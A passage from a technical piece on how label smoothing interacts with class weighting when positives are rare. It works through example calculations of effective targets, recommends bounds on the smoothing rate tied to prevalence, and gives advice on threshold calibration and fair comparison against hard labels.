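Recent work on imbalanced data often combines light smoothing with extra weight on the rare class. *Hybrid quantum learning for imbalanced blood-cell classification* (2026) uses r = 0.05 together with class weights and more frequent sampling of rare cells. *MSFA-Net* (2026), a detector of a rare type of star, smooths and weights its labels in a single loss. Because both combine these techniques, it is hard to tell from their overall results what effect smoothing alone had.

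*AffectFlow-DINO* (2026) varied the smoothing rate separately in a system that recognises facial expressions. A rate of 0.05 gave a small gain, but 0.20 scored worse than hard labels. The paper concludes that smoothing alone does not close the gap caused by imbalance. Giving positives extra weight produced a larger gain of 0.043 in the same system's task of detecting facial muscle movements.

At low prevalence, the effect of label smoothing depends heavily on how it is combined with class weighting. Suppose an operator gives positives a weight of 999 in the million-event example, so that both classes count equally. If the weight multiplies the whole loss of each positive example, the negatives supply only 5% of the weighted positive target, and smoothing at r = 0.1 does little harm. A clean posterior of 0.01 then gives an output of 0.87, compared with 0.91 without smoothing.

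If the class weight multiplies every positive-class term, it also multiplies the small positive target that smoothing gives each negative. A negative then has a weight of 0.05 × 999 = 49.95 pulling its output up and 0.95 pulling it down, so its effective target is 0.98. Every event scores above 0.98, and a threshold of 0.5 flags them all. The operator can avoid this by weighting whole examples, or by sampling positives more often instead of using class weights.

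### When to use smoothing on rare positives

Softening is best justified when the operator can tell from the labelling process where the errors are, such as at the edges of a time window. The operator should then soften only those labels. Softening labels because a model gives them a low probability needs a separate check of how many positives are affected, since there may be only a few dozen in total.

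Uniform smoothing needs a low rate. If r is no more than twice the prevalence, the negatives supply at most about half of the total positive target. At a prevalence of 0.1%, this limits r to 0.002, compared with the usual 0.1, and at that limit a clean posterior of 0.01 gives an output of 0.011. An operator who wants stronger smoothing can move the targets towards the prevalence or convert the threshold with the formula. In either case, the final threshold should be set using verified benign events that the classifier did not train on.

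Any trial should include r = 0 and a version with hard labels and a tuned threshold. Otherwise a shift in the effective threshold can look like better detection. The comparison should use the share of positives caught at the false-positive rate the operator can tolerate, measured on recent benign events that include unfamiliar kinds. Xia and colleagues' results on sketches suggest that smoothing harms detection most on unfamiliar cases, and an average over familiar cases would hide this.
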